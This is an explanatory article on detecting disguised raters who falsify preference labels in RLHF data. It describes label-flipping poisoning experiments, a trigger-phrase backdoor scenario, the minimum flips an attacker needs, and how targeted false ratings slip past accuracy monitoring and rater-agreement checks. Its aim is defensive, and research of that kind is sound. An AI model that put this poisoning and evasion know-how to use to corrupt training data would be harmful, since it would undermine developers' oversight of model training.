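# Detecting disguised raters in the human feedback that trains reward models

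## How human ratings train a reward model, and who might rate falsely

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. The people who compare or score these outputs are called raters. For chatbots, a rater usually reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response. The two responses and the rater's choice form a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to score any response, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

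The method spread because good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work from 2011 on learning from pairwise preferences, and attributes its appeal to the fact that systems often find ways to collect a hand-written reward without doing the intended task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the version now in standard use. However, a reward model learns about quality only through raters' reports, which raters can falsify.

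### From the rater's screen to the reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. Response A explains in three plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B is longer and friendlier, but claims that the sky mirrors the sea. A rater reads the prompt and both responses, chooses A and, on some projects, writes a sentence or two explaining why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected written reasons like these along with the preferences, and used a language model to sort the reasons by the factors they mentioned. Of the reasons, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the project's own rating criteria, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophancy.

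Commercial rating work can be more elaborate. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and evaluate the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, raters write down what the user was trying to accomplish, critique several versions of the chatbot's reply, and rate them on a scale of one to seven. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

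Developers usually reduce scores and rankings to pairs before training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to keep only which response was preferred, so scores of 5 and 2 give the same training example as scores of 5 and 4. Meta also used the size of the gap for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person's judgment. OpenAI weighted the pairs so that prompts with many responses would not dominate the training.

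To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of response A is written as $e^{r_A}$, where $r_A$ is its reward score, the probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

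$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

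$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. From the difference of 1, it predicts a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Training then raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The strength of this adjustment is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.27 if the rater chooses A and 0.73 if the rater chooses B. The unexpected choice therefore has almost three times as strong an effect on this pair's scores as the expected one, whether the rater lied, made a mistake or honestly disagreed. If a hundred people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share who chose A. If 73 of them chose A, the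 scores settle at a difference of about 1.

Neither formula includes the rater's identity or written reason for the choice. Checking whether a choice was sincere therefore requires records that the standard training procedure does not use.

In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot to raise its expected reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Current training goes through many rounds and mixes in other signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers and judgments from other language models. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. It matters who the raters are in every variant that uses human preferences.

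### Five kinds of rater

Honest raters make mistakes. Casper and colleagues list lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure among the reasons, and cite a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. A Project Lily rater complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Two conscientious raters could therefore follow different versions of a rule and disagree. An honest rater's errors would probably fall mostly on close or difficult pairs and favour no particular cause. But Casper and colleagues note that raters can share a misconception or a habit, which can make many honest people wrong in the same direction.

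An honest rater with a minority view shows a different pattern, disagreeing consistently with the majority on certain subjects but agreeing as usual elsewhere. Honest disagreement can be very common. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time, and had them judge answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, ranged from about −12 to 27. None of the students was cheating, though four is a small sample and the study concerned public chatbot leaderboards, not reward-model data.

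A careless rater saves effort by answering at random or by habit, and has no aim for the model. The incentive is plain enough, since employers often pay raters per item. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the behaviour with a simple model. On each item the rater either takes care, and then prefers A with the probability $p$ that holds in the population as a whole, or does not, and then tosses a coin. A rater who is careless on a share $c$ of the items will choose A with probability

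$$(1-c)\,p + \tfrac{c}{2}$$

If 90% of people prefer response A in a pair, a rater who carelessly picks at random half the time chooses A 70% of the time. Random choices move the result towards 50%, so this kind of carelessness weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it. Habits do more harm but are easier to see in the record. For instance, a rater who always picks the longer response trains the reward model to score longer responses higher.

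A strategic rater wants the model to share their views. Liu and colleagues contrast their coin-tossing rater with those in a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan, where raters misreport how strongly they prefer a response to pull the combined result towards their own interests. On a scale from one to seven, such a rater can exaggerate by giving an extreme score for a mild preference. A choice between two responses leaves no room to exaggerate, and a strategic rater who picks the response they prefer is indistinguishable from an honest rater with the same opinion. They rate falsely only when they pick a response they consider worse, such as a badly argued answer that takes their side in a political dispute.

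A saboteur wants to make the model worse, and a paid manipulator wants a particular result, for themselves or for a client. Neither cares whether a rating reflects anybody's opinion. Zhao and colleagues describe one case on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots and the votes determine a public ranking. A dishonest developer repeatedly submits a prompt, runs a program that recognises the output of the developer's own model, and votes for that model whenever it appears. Casper and colleagues describe a case closer to reward models, in which a rater prefers harmful behaviour every time a certain trigger phrase appears, so that the finished model behaves badly only when the phrase is present. They considered it unclear how feasible this was, though a similar attack had worked with very few examples on another kind of training data. Choices like these are targeted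 false ratings, which depart from honest opinion only on items the rater picks for their content.

The five kinds describe ratings better than they describe people, because the same person can be careful in the morning, careless by evening, and partisan whenever a particular subject comes up.

### What makes a rater disguised

A disguised rater gives some ratings falsely on purpose and shapes the rest of the work to look like an honest rater's. This definition excludes a saboteur who chooses the worse response every time, since a comparison with other raters would show it quickly. It also excludes a careless rater, who may hide the carelessness but isn't trying to get any particular falsehood into the data.

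Suppose that two honest raters agree on 70% of preference pairs. A saboteur who reverses every choice agrees with an honest rater on only 30%, which a supervisor would easily notice. A disguised rater who reverses one choice in ten, on pairs where honest raters agree at the usual rate, agrees on 66%. So does an honest but tired rater who chooses at random on one pair in five. Their agreement rates are identical, but the tired rater's errors are scattered, while the disguised rater's all serve the same end.

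Reducing scores to pairs also helps the disguised rater. On a seven-point scale, scoring the better response 4 and the worse one 5 produces the same false pair as scoring them 1 and 7, but the smaller gap looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Later disguises involve more than the ratings, such as comments that a rater has an AI system write.

### Why there are no labels to check against

Ordinary methods of catching disguised raters require either the correct answers or a set of raters known to have cheated, and preference data usually include neither.

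Many preference questions have no correct answer. Liu and colleagues contrast them with deciding whether a picture contains a cat, since two raters may legitimately prefer different responses. The standard statistical model treats an honest choice as a random draw from the opinions of the whole population. If 70% of people would prefer A, then 30% of honest choices will go to B, so a single choice of B does not show that a rater is dishonest. Employers can catch some bad work by mixing in test items with known answers, but these suit facts better than preferences, and according to Tom's Hardware, Project Lily does not involve grading factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Asking an expert to rate the same items only adds another person's preferences. Employers also cannot judge a rater's honesty from the finished chatbot's performance because, as Liu and colleagues point out,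 it reflects the combined work of many raters and is known only later.

The shortage of known cheats is harder to fix. A bank can build and test a card fraud detector using past frauds that customers have confirmed, but nobody has a comparable list of people who falsified preference ratings. Even on Chatbot Arena, Zhao and colleagues found no studies of how average users behave and had no way to estimate the share who vote carelessly. A list of people who had been caught would still be unrepresentative, because it would include only the raters whose disguise failed.

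The remaining checks are label-free, meaning they use neither known correct ratings nor known dishonest raters. They look for patterns that honest work should not produce, such as one person's choices departing from everyone else's on a single subject. An employer who runs such a check on real data doesn't know which raters are honest, so they cannot directly count the cheats it missed or measure its false positive rate, the share of honest raters or honest ratings that it flags. Researchers work around this by adding artificial cheats to real data, but the result then depends on how well those cheats resemble real ones.

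### The 404 Media investigation of September 2026

There is little evidence that anyone in this line of work rates falsely on purpose, and the most direct account is recent. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. The article mainly found carelessness. Two of the three said employers had removed people for using AI to do the rating work, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted doing so and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies such contractors. Mercor told Cox that it removes experts immediately when it confirms that they have used AI to complete a task. OpenAI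 declined to comment, according to the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

The documents also describe how some contractors review the work of others. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI text and very fast completion, and they consider these signs together rather than relying on any one. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI use, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The rule is about AI use, but raters who falsify their choices could also adapt to checks they know about, and they have more reason to do so.

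A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," they said, in the fuller quotation given by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

All four contractors are anonymous. The only evidence of the sabotage is one person's description of their own conduct. No ratings have been published to confirm it, no company is named as the victim, and nothing in the account places it at OpenAI. One case cannot show how common sabotage is, and another contractor's remark that "tons" had been caught among thousands refers to AI use. Still, the account makes it hard to treat deliberate false rating as purely hypothetical. The saboteur was unsure how much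 difference the false choices made, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

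## What false ratings can achieve

Researchers have falsified labels in preference datasets, trained models on them and measured what changed. No real saboteurs took part, so the experiments don't measure how often raters supply false labels. The effects range from barely measurable to complete control over how a reward model scores one response. They depend on how many labels are false, which ones, and how much of the dataset the person falsifying them can see.

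### Honest preferences, false reports

Some raters give false ratings without meaning harm, to move the result toward what they sincerely want. Suppose three raters report how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer averages their answers. They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average to 0.5. If the third rater reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to about 0.57, closer to the 0.8 that rater wants. The first rater has the same incentive in the other direction. If they respond by reporting 0, the average returns to 0.5, but two of the three reports are now false and the raters look more divided than they are.

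In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) give two everyday examples of misreporting. A user may score a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards their real opinion, and a weather forecaster may overstate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast. They assume such misreporting happens and do not measure how often raters of AI responses exaggerate. They prove that plain averaging never singles out the most accurate rater, so its extra error compared with that rater persists as more ratings come in. A simulation with randomly generated preferences gave the same result.

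*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that professional raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. It cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which holds that when at least three outcomes are possible and any of them can win, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

Raters who only choose between two responses can still exaggerate over a series of choices, because a reward model learns from many pairs at once. A rater who wants briefer chatbots can pick the shorter response even when they think the longer one is better. Each choice makes the reward model favour brevity a little more. This is equivalent to reporting 1.0 instead of 0.8, and it appears in the record as an overly consistent preference.

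### Changing labels for a purpose

In their 2023 experiment, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the whole preference dataset and flip 5% of its labels, so that the rejected response was recorded as the preferred one. Raters had compared the responses for harmfulness, but the attacker wanted longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The researchers trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning. LLaMA-7B's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and it gave a longer answer than the cleanly trained version to 73.1% of the test prompts. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell only slightly, from 69.92% to 68.95%.

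Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder version, flipping the same number of labels at random among pairs where the original label favoured the shorter response. Answers then averaged 74 tokens, so the careful selection roughly doubled the gain in length. The careful selection also did less visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% for the clean model to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the cruder version. Flipping labels to favour exclamation marks also worked, raising their frequency in the model's responses from 1.7% to 76.3%.

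A narrower aim can require far fewer false labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants the reward model to score one particular response above or below the alternatives. To make the task hard, they promoted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. In their main tests, the attacker again saw the whole dataset. With a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset of about 30,000 items, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, succeeded completely. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning. In a separate test with a randomly chosen target, the chatbot picked the target response less than 1% of the time before the attack, 93% of the time after 1% of the labels were flipped, and 99% after 5% were flipped.

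The 0.3% figure comes from a single run, because the training was expensive, and from an unusually repetitive dataset. The dataset contained relatively few prompts and responses, so many comparisons involved nearly the same text and false labels reinforced one another. Attacks elsewhere needed more false labels. With product ratings from Amazon, the attacker needed to falsify 5% of the labels for complete success and reached 60–70% with 1%. In three simulated robot-control tasks, falsifying 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time in one task and just over 50% in the other two. How easily an attacker can promote a response therefore depends a good deal on how similar the pairs in a dataset are.

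Current work asks how few flips an attacker could manage with. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published in May, examine direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their attacker knows the full dataset and has a specific finished model in mind. For the mathematics they use a simplified, log-linear model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. In that setting, flipping one label changes the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, by a fixed amount:

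$$\Delta g = \beta\,(\psi_{\text{chosen}} - \psi_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of features of each response and $\beta$ is a constant in the training method. The change stays the same however far training has progressed, so an attacker with the dataset can work out the effect of every possible flip in advance. The same property sets a minimum on the number of flips. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient that the honest data produce at the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least

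$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips to reach the target exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of size 3, for example, no fewer than 15 flips could do it. The further a target lies from what honest raters want, the larger this gradient generally is. The paper also gives conditions under which no small set of flips can succeed, for instance when each flip has a weak effect and different flips push the model in different directions.

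Yang and colleagues tested their methods on small samples from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, flipping 7 of 50 labels in one case and 10 of 401 in another. In the 50-pair case, the attacked model ended up 0.224 from the cleanly trained model but only about 0.012 from the attacker's target. But they had built each target by flipping a known set of labels, so they knew a successful attack was possible. They also didn't train a full language model. The experiment shows that an attacker with the data can find the right labels to flip, but it is weaker evidence about which goals an attacker could achieve.

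### Swapping labels at random

Random errors need much larger numbers to do comparable harm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, a March paper by a different researcher from the Wu of the 2024 study, measured their effect on two reward models. One used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion. Both learned from 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, after Wu had swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels at random. Wu repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma, and tested every version on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. (The paper also includes a human experiment, in which most people failed to notice that the researcher had swapped their choices.)

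The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Based on fitted curves, the margin halves at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, the larger model. Production reward models are larger still and might tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The corruption was also added to data that already contained errors, at a rate Wu puts at 10–15%.

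Wu tested the practical effect of a weaker reward model by having another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and letting each reward model pick the best answer to each prompt. The clean reward model then scored the picks. Answers picked by a clean model scored 0.335 higher on average than a single answer taken without picking, while those picked by a model trained with half its labels swapped scored no higher. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, in which the damage could be larger or smaller.

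The effect of swapping labels depended on which pairs were swapped as well as how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or those with the smallest (close pairs). Swapping clear pairs left most of the signal intact in both models, while swapping close pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa ordered 40% of the test pairs differently from its clean version after the close-pair swaps, compared with 23% after the clear-pair swaps and 44% after random swaps on half of all labels. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment does not test that explanation separately.

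Two responses are "close" here if they are similar in quality, even if they take opposite approaches. In the DPO formula above, flips have the most effect on pairs whose features differ most, and some of those pairs may well be close in quality.

Disguised raters are also hardest to detect on close pairs, because honest raters disagree most on them and a false choice looks like ordinary disagreement.

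### Why accuracy monitoring misses the damage

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher. In Wu's experiment, this accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%.

Accuracy counts which response comes out ahead and ignores by how much. Suppose a share $p$ of honest raters prefer response A, and random swaps affect a share $s$ of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes

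$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of raters prefer A and 10% of the labels are swapped, 82% of the labels still favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. With 30% swapped, it shrinks to about 0.7. Response A still scores higher in every case, so the pair counts as correct, but the chatbot gets much less extra reward for giving the better answer.

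Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa reversed its ordering on 11.3% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean data would probably reverse some pairs too.

Even a visible drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, so a reward model that disagrees with a third of the labels may be working normally. Wu and colleagues argue that a drop of more than ten points might not make preference data look suspicious, because people would attribute it to differences of opinion.

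Targeted false ratings are even harder to detect from an overall average. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions beginning with "How". The reward model's safety accuracy on those questions fell from 71.0% to 60.2%, but on all other questions it rose slightly, from 69.7% to 70.1%. A developer who looked only at the combined figure would miss most of the drop. These experiments used unaltered test data, but in real monitoring the same raters may label both the training pairs and the test pairs. A reward model that has learned a falsehood from them will then be scored as correct when it repeats it.

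The reward model's own scores don't reveal the damage either. In the 64-answer test, every corrupted model's scores rose as it had more answers to choose from, including those of the model that did no better than chance. Wu found two statistical tests that do reveal the damage. One compares several trained models and detected even 10% corruption. The other, a simpler comparison between single models, detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and corruption of 20% or more every time. Both tests need a reward model trained on data known to be clean, which an employer with disguised raters does not have.

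### What a few raters could bring about

Random swaps cause serious harm only in large numbers, which a small group cannot produce. In a project with 100 raters and equal workloads, about 16 people would have to reverse every choice they make to halve DeBERTa's margin, and a comparison with other raters would quickly expose them. Disguised raters who falsify one choice in ten could not halve the margin even if all 100 took part, since only 10% of the labels would be false. The contractor in Cox's investigation who sometimes chose the worst response, with no particular goal for the model, probably had little effect alone.

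An attacker who controls the whole dataset can do much more with fewer changes, but this requires access to the stored data, which an intruder or an employee of the company that collects it might have. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that, starting from any set of flipped labels, such an attacker can often find a smaller set with the same effect, particularly when the dataset is much larger than the number of features in the reward model. They describe a rater who can change only labels as "arguably the most realistic scenario", but their attacker can also see the labelled dataset, while an ordinary rater sees only the pairs assigned to them. If an attack depended on 90 particular labels, and the employer assigned each pair to one of 70 raters at random, four conspiring raters would together receive about five of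 the 90 pairs.

Targeted swaps are the realistic danger from a few raters, because they do not always depend on particular labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), an October follow-up, tries to limit the effect of flips without identifying them. It distinguishes targeted swaps from the random noise caused by raters' errors and limited knowledge. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 items in the dataset behind their safety experiment, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6%. That figure assumes that workloads are equal and the four falsify every choice. If they falsified only one choice in ten to avoid detection, they would corrupt about 0.6%, still twice the share that promoted a single response in the 2024 experiment.

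Whether 0.6% would be enough depends on which pairs the disguised raters receive. In a repetitive dataset, many different labels would work. When Wu and colleagues limited the attacker to part of the data, success declined fairly slowly, but they reported this only for simulated control tasks and video games, not for language models. Changing every answer, such as by making it longer as in the 2023 experiment, looks much harder. Flipping 5% of the labels would take 35 of the 70 raters if each falsified one choice in ten.

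A few raters would have the most influence over a subject that few others rate. Suppose 200 of a project's 100,000 preference pairs concern one medicine, and five raters with medical training label 40 of those pairs each. If two of them reverse half their choices, they falsify 20% of the labels on the medicine but 0.04% of the labels in the dataset.

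## Comparing raters with one another

When several raters judge the same preference pairs, their employer can count how often any two of them agree. The employer can then estimate each rater's accuracy from these agreement rates alone, without knowing the correct answer to any pair. Most of the research on this comes from crowdsourcing, in which many people online label the same images or sentences.

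The calculation assumes that one response in each pair is better. For preferences, "better" can only mean that most people in some population would choose it, so an "accurate" rater is one who usually agrees with that majority.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Write a vote for response A as +1 and a vote for response B as −1. Let $t$ be +1 if A is the better response and −1 if B is, and let $v_i$ be the vote of rater $i$. The product $v_i t$ is then +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong. For a rater who is right with probability $p_i$, it averages

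$$a_i = p_i - (1-p_i) = 2p_i - 1$$

A rater who is always right has an $a$ of 1, one who tosses a coin has 0, and one who is always wrong has −1.

Nobody can measure $a_i$ directly, because it depends on the unknown $t$. But multiplying two raters' votes together removes $t$. Since $t^2 = 1$, the product $v_i v_j$ equals $(v_i t)(v_j t)$. If the two raters make their errors independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

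$$\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = \mathbb{E}[v_i t]\;\mathbb{E}[v_j t] = a_i a_j$$

The left side is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. Anyone with the votes can compute it.

Suppose that raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of their shared pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 30%, and raters 2 and 3 on 35%. The three products are 0.48, −0.40 and −0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only $a_1$:

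$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.48 \times (-0.40)}{-0.30} = 0.64$$

If $a_1$ is 0.8, then $a_2$ is 0.6 and $a_3$ is −0.5, so the raters' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 25%. Reversing rater 3's votes would make them right 75% of the time.

However, the values −0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 give the same products, and would mean accuracies of 10%, 20% and 75%. The votes cannot show which solution is right. The usual way to fix the signs is to assume that most raters do better than chance, which here rules out the second solution. Knowing that one particular rater does better than chance would also be enough.

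Two raters are too few for this calculation because they give only one product for two unknowns. Ten raters give 45 products for ten unknowns, and the extra products let us test the assumptions. For example, if some pairs of responses are hard for everyone, raters will tend to err on the same pairs, and no set of ten values will fit all 45 products well.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy figure doesn't show habits such as favouring the first response or calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. The Dawid-Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, instead gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the rater might give. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of crowdsourcing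 methods by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), identifies the model's key assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's answer carries no information about another's.

At the start, neither the true answers nor the confusion matrices are known, so the method estimates each from the other in a loop:

1. Guess the answer to each pair, for instance by majority vote.
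2. Treat the guesses as true and fill in each rater's confusion matrix by counting how often the rater gave each answer.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer to each pair, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting with these probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this loop to preference votes with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. If $\pi_t$ is the share of pairs whose true answer is $t$, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer to pair $i$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$, step 3 calculates

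$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $\gamma_{it}$ is the probability that $t$ is the true answer to pair $i$. The next round of step 2 uses these probabilities as fractional counts, taken over the pairs that rater $j$ judged:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,[\,y_{ij}=k\,]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the rater answered $k$ and 0 otherwise.

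The three raters from the example above show how this can overturn a majority. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better, rater 1 votes for A, and raters 2 and 3 vote for B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.135. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.135 / 0.155, or about 87%. Because rater 3 is usually wrong, their vote for B is evidence for A. In the next round, this pair adds 0.87 to the count of times that rater 2 answered B when A was better, and 0.13 to the count of times they correctly answered B.

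Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but depending on the starting guess, the loop can settle on a solution that is not the best overall. If most of the initial majority votes are wrong, it may well settle on one that swaps the right and wrong answers.

A confusion matrix also shows whether a rater's answers carry any information. For a choice between A and B, a simple score is

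$$P(\text{rater answers A} \mid \text{A is better}) - P(\text{rater answers A} \mid \text{B is better})$$

A rater who tosses a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and one who always answers A scores 1 − 1 = 0. If a rater is equally accurate whichever response is better, the score equals $a$, so the three raters above score 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5. A score near zero suggests carelessness, while a clearly negative one suggests that the rater misunderstood the instructions or is reversing answers on purpose. According to *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020), Raykar and Yu developed a method in 2012 to remove raters who answer at random.

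### Adversaries who coordinate

The independence assumption fails when dishonest raters work together. Suppose two colluders are each right 75% of the time ($a = 0.5$) but always give the same answer, while an honest third rater is right 90% of the time ($a = 0.8$). The product of the colluders' votes is always 1, whereas it would average 0.25 if they made errors independently. The product of either colluder's vote and the honest rater's vote averages 0.40. From these averages, the formula gives the colluders an accuracy of 100% and the honest rater 70%.

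Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) addressed deliberate adversaries in *Identifying unreliable and adversarial workers in crowdsourced labeling tasks*. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021), the 2017 algorithm detects adversaries by assigning penalties, handles tasks with two possible answers, and assumes that most raters are honest. The adversaries it covers include groups that give every item the same label.

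Ma and Olshevsky allow adversaries to answer in any way, but assume that each honest rater is equally accurate on every item. Their method uses the full table of products $a_i a_j$. Among honest raters, this table is a rank-one matrix, meaning that its rows are multiples of one another. For example, the row of a rater with an $a$ of 0.8 is twice that of a rater with an $a$ of 0.4. An adversary can make every entry in their own row and column meaningless, and the method has to recover the rest without knowing which rows are bad.

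The method repeatedly re-estimates each rater's $a_i$ using their partners. Dividing the product $a_i a_j$ by the current estimate of $a_j$ gives one estimate of $a_i$ for each partner. Suppose five partners give estimates of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 1.90 for the same rater. The method discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values, here one of each, and averages the rest to get 0.80. It works with absolute values throughout and restores the signs at the end. Adversaries can distort an honest rater's estimate only if enough of them are among that rater's partners to survive the trimming.

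The number of adversaries this method can tolerate therefore depends on which raters share items. When the employer assigns items at random, the method can in theory tolerate a share of roughly $1/(2\log\log n)$ among $n$ raters. This share falls towards zero as $n$ grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% for ten billion raters. The method did better in experiments. Ma and Olshevsky added artificial adversaries to 17 public crowdsourcing datasets, and their method made the fewest labelling errors on 16 of them. On five of the larger datasets, it tolerated adversaries making up about half of the raters. It did worst on a dataset whose ordinary raters were unreliable, and other methods did better on some datasets without added adversaries. The most damaging adversaries in their simulations answered correctly less than half the time, coordinated closely, and shared items with many other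 raters.

Traganitis and Giannakis use the fuller Dawid-Skene model, which lets honest raters have different error rates for different answers. With $K$ possible answers, each honest rater's agreement rates with everyone else are then a combination of at most $K^2$ basic patterns. They look for a group of raters whose agreement rates fit such a combination and put the remaining raters in a second group. The method requires honest raters to be better than chance, differ from one another, and number more than $K^2$, which means at least five for a choice between two answers and ten if ties are allowed. Adversaries may collude but must not see the honest raters' answers.

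The grouping does not reveal which group is honest. If the employer assumes the larger group is honest, the method can tolerate adversaries up to half of the raters. If the employer knows one rater to be honest, the method could in principle tolerate far more, such as 50 adversaries among 60 raters when ties are allowed. In simulations with 60 raters, three possible answers and 5,000 items, the method detected nearly all adversaries who gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. It missed adversaries who imitated honest raters' errors and falsified only a few items, which is much closer to how a disguised rater would behave. On some real datasets, the accuracy of the final labels also dipped when only 10% of the raters were adversaries, possibly because the method does not reliably separate a small group from a large one.

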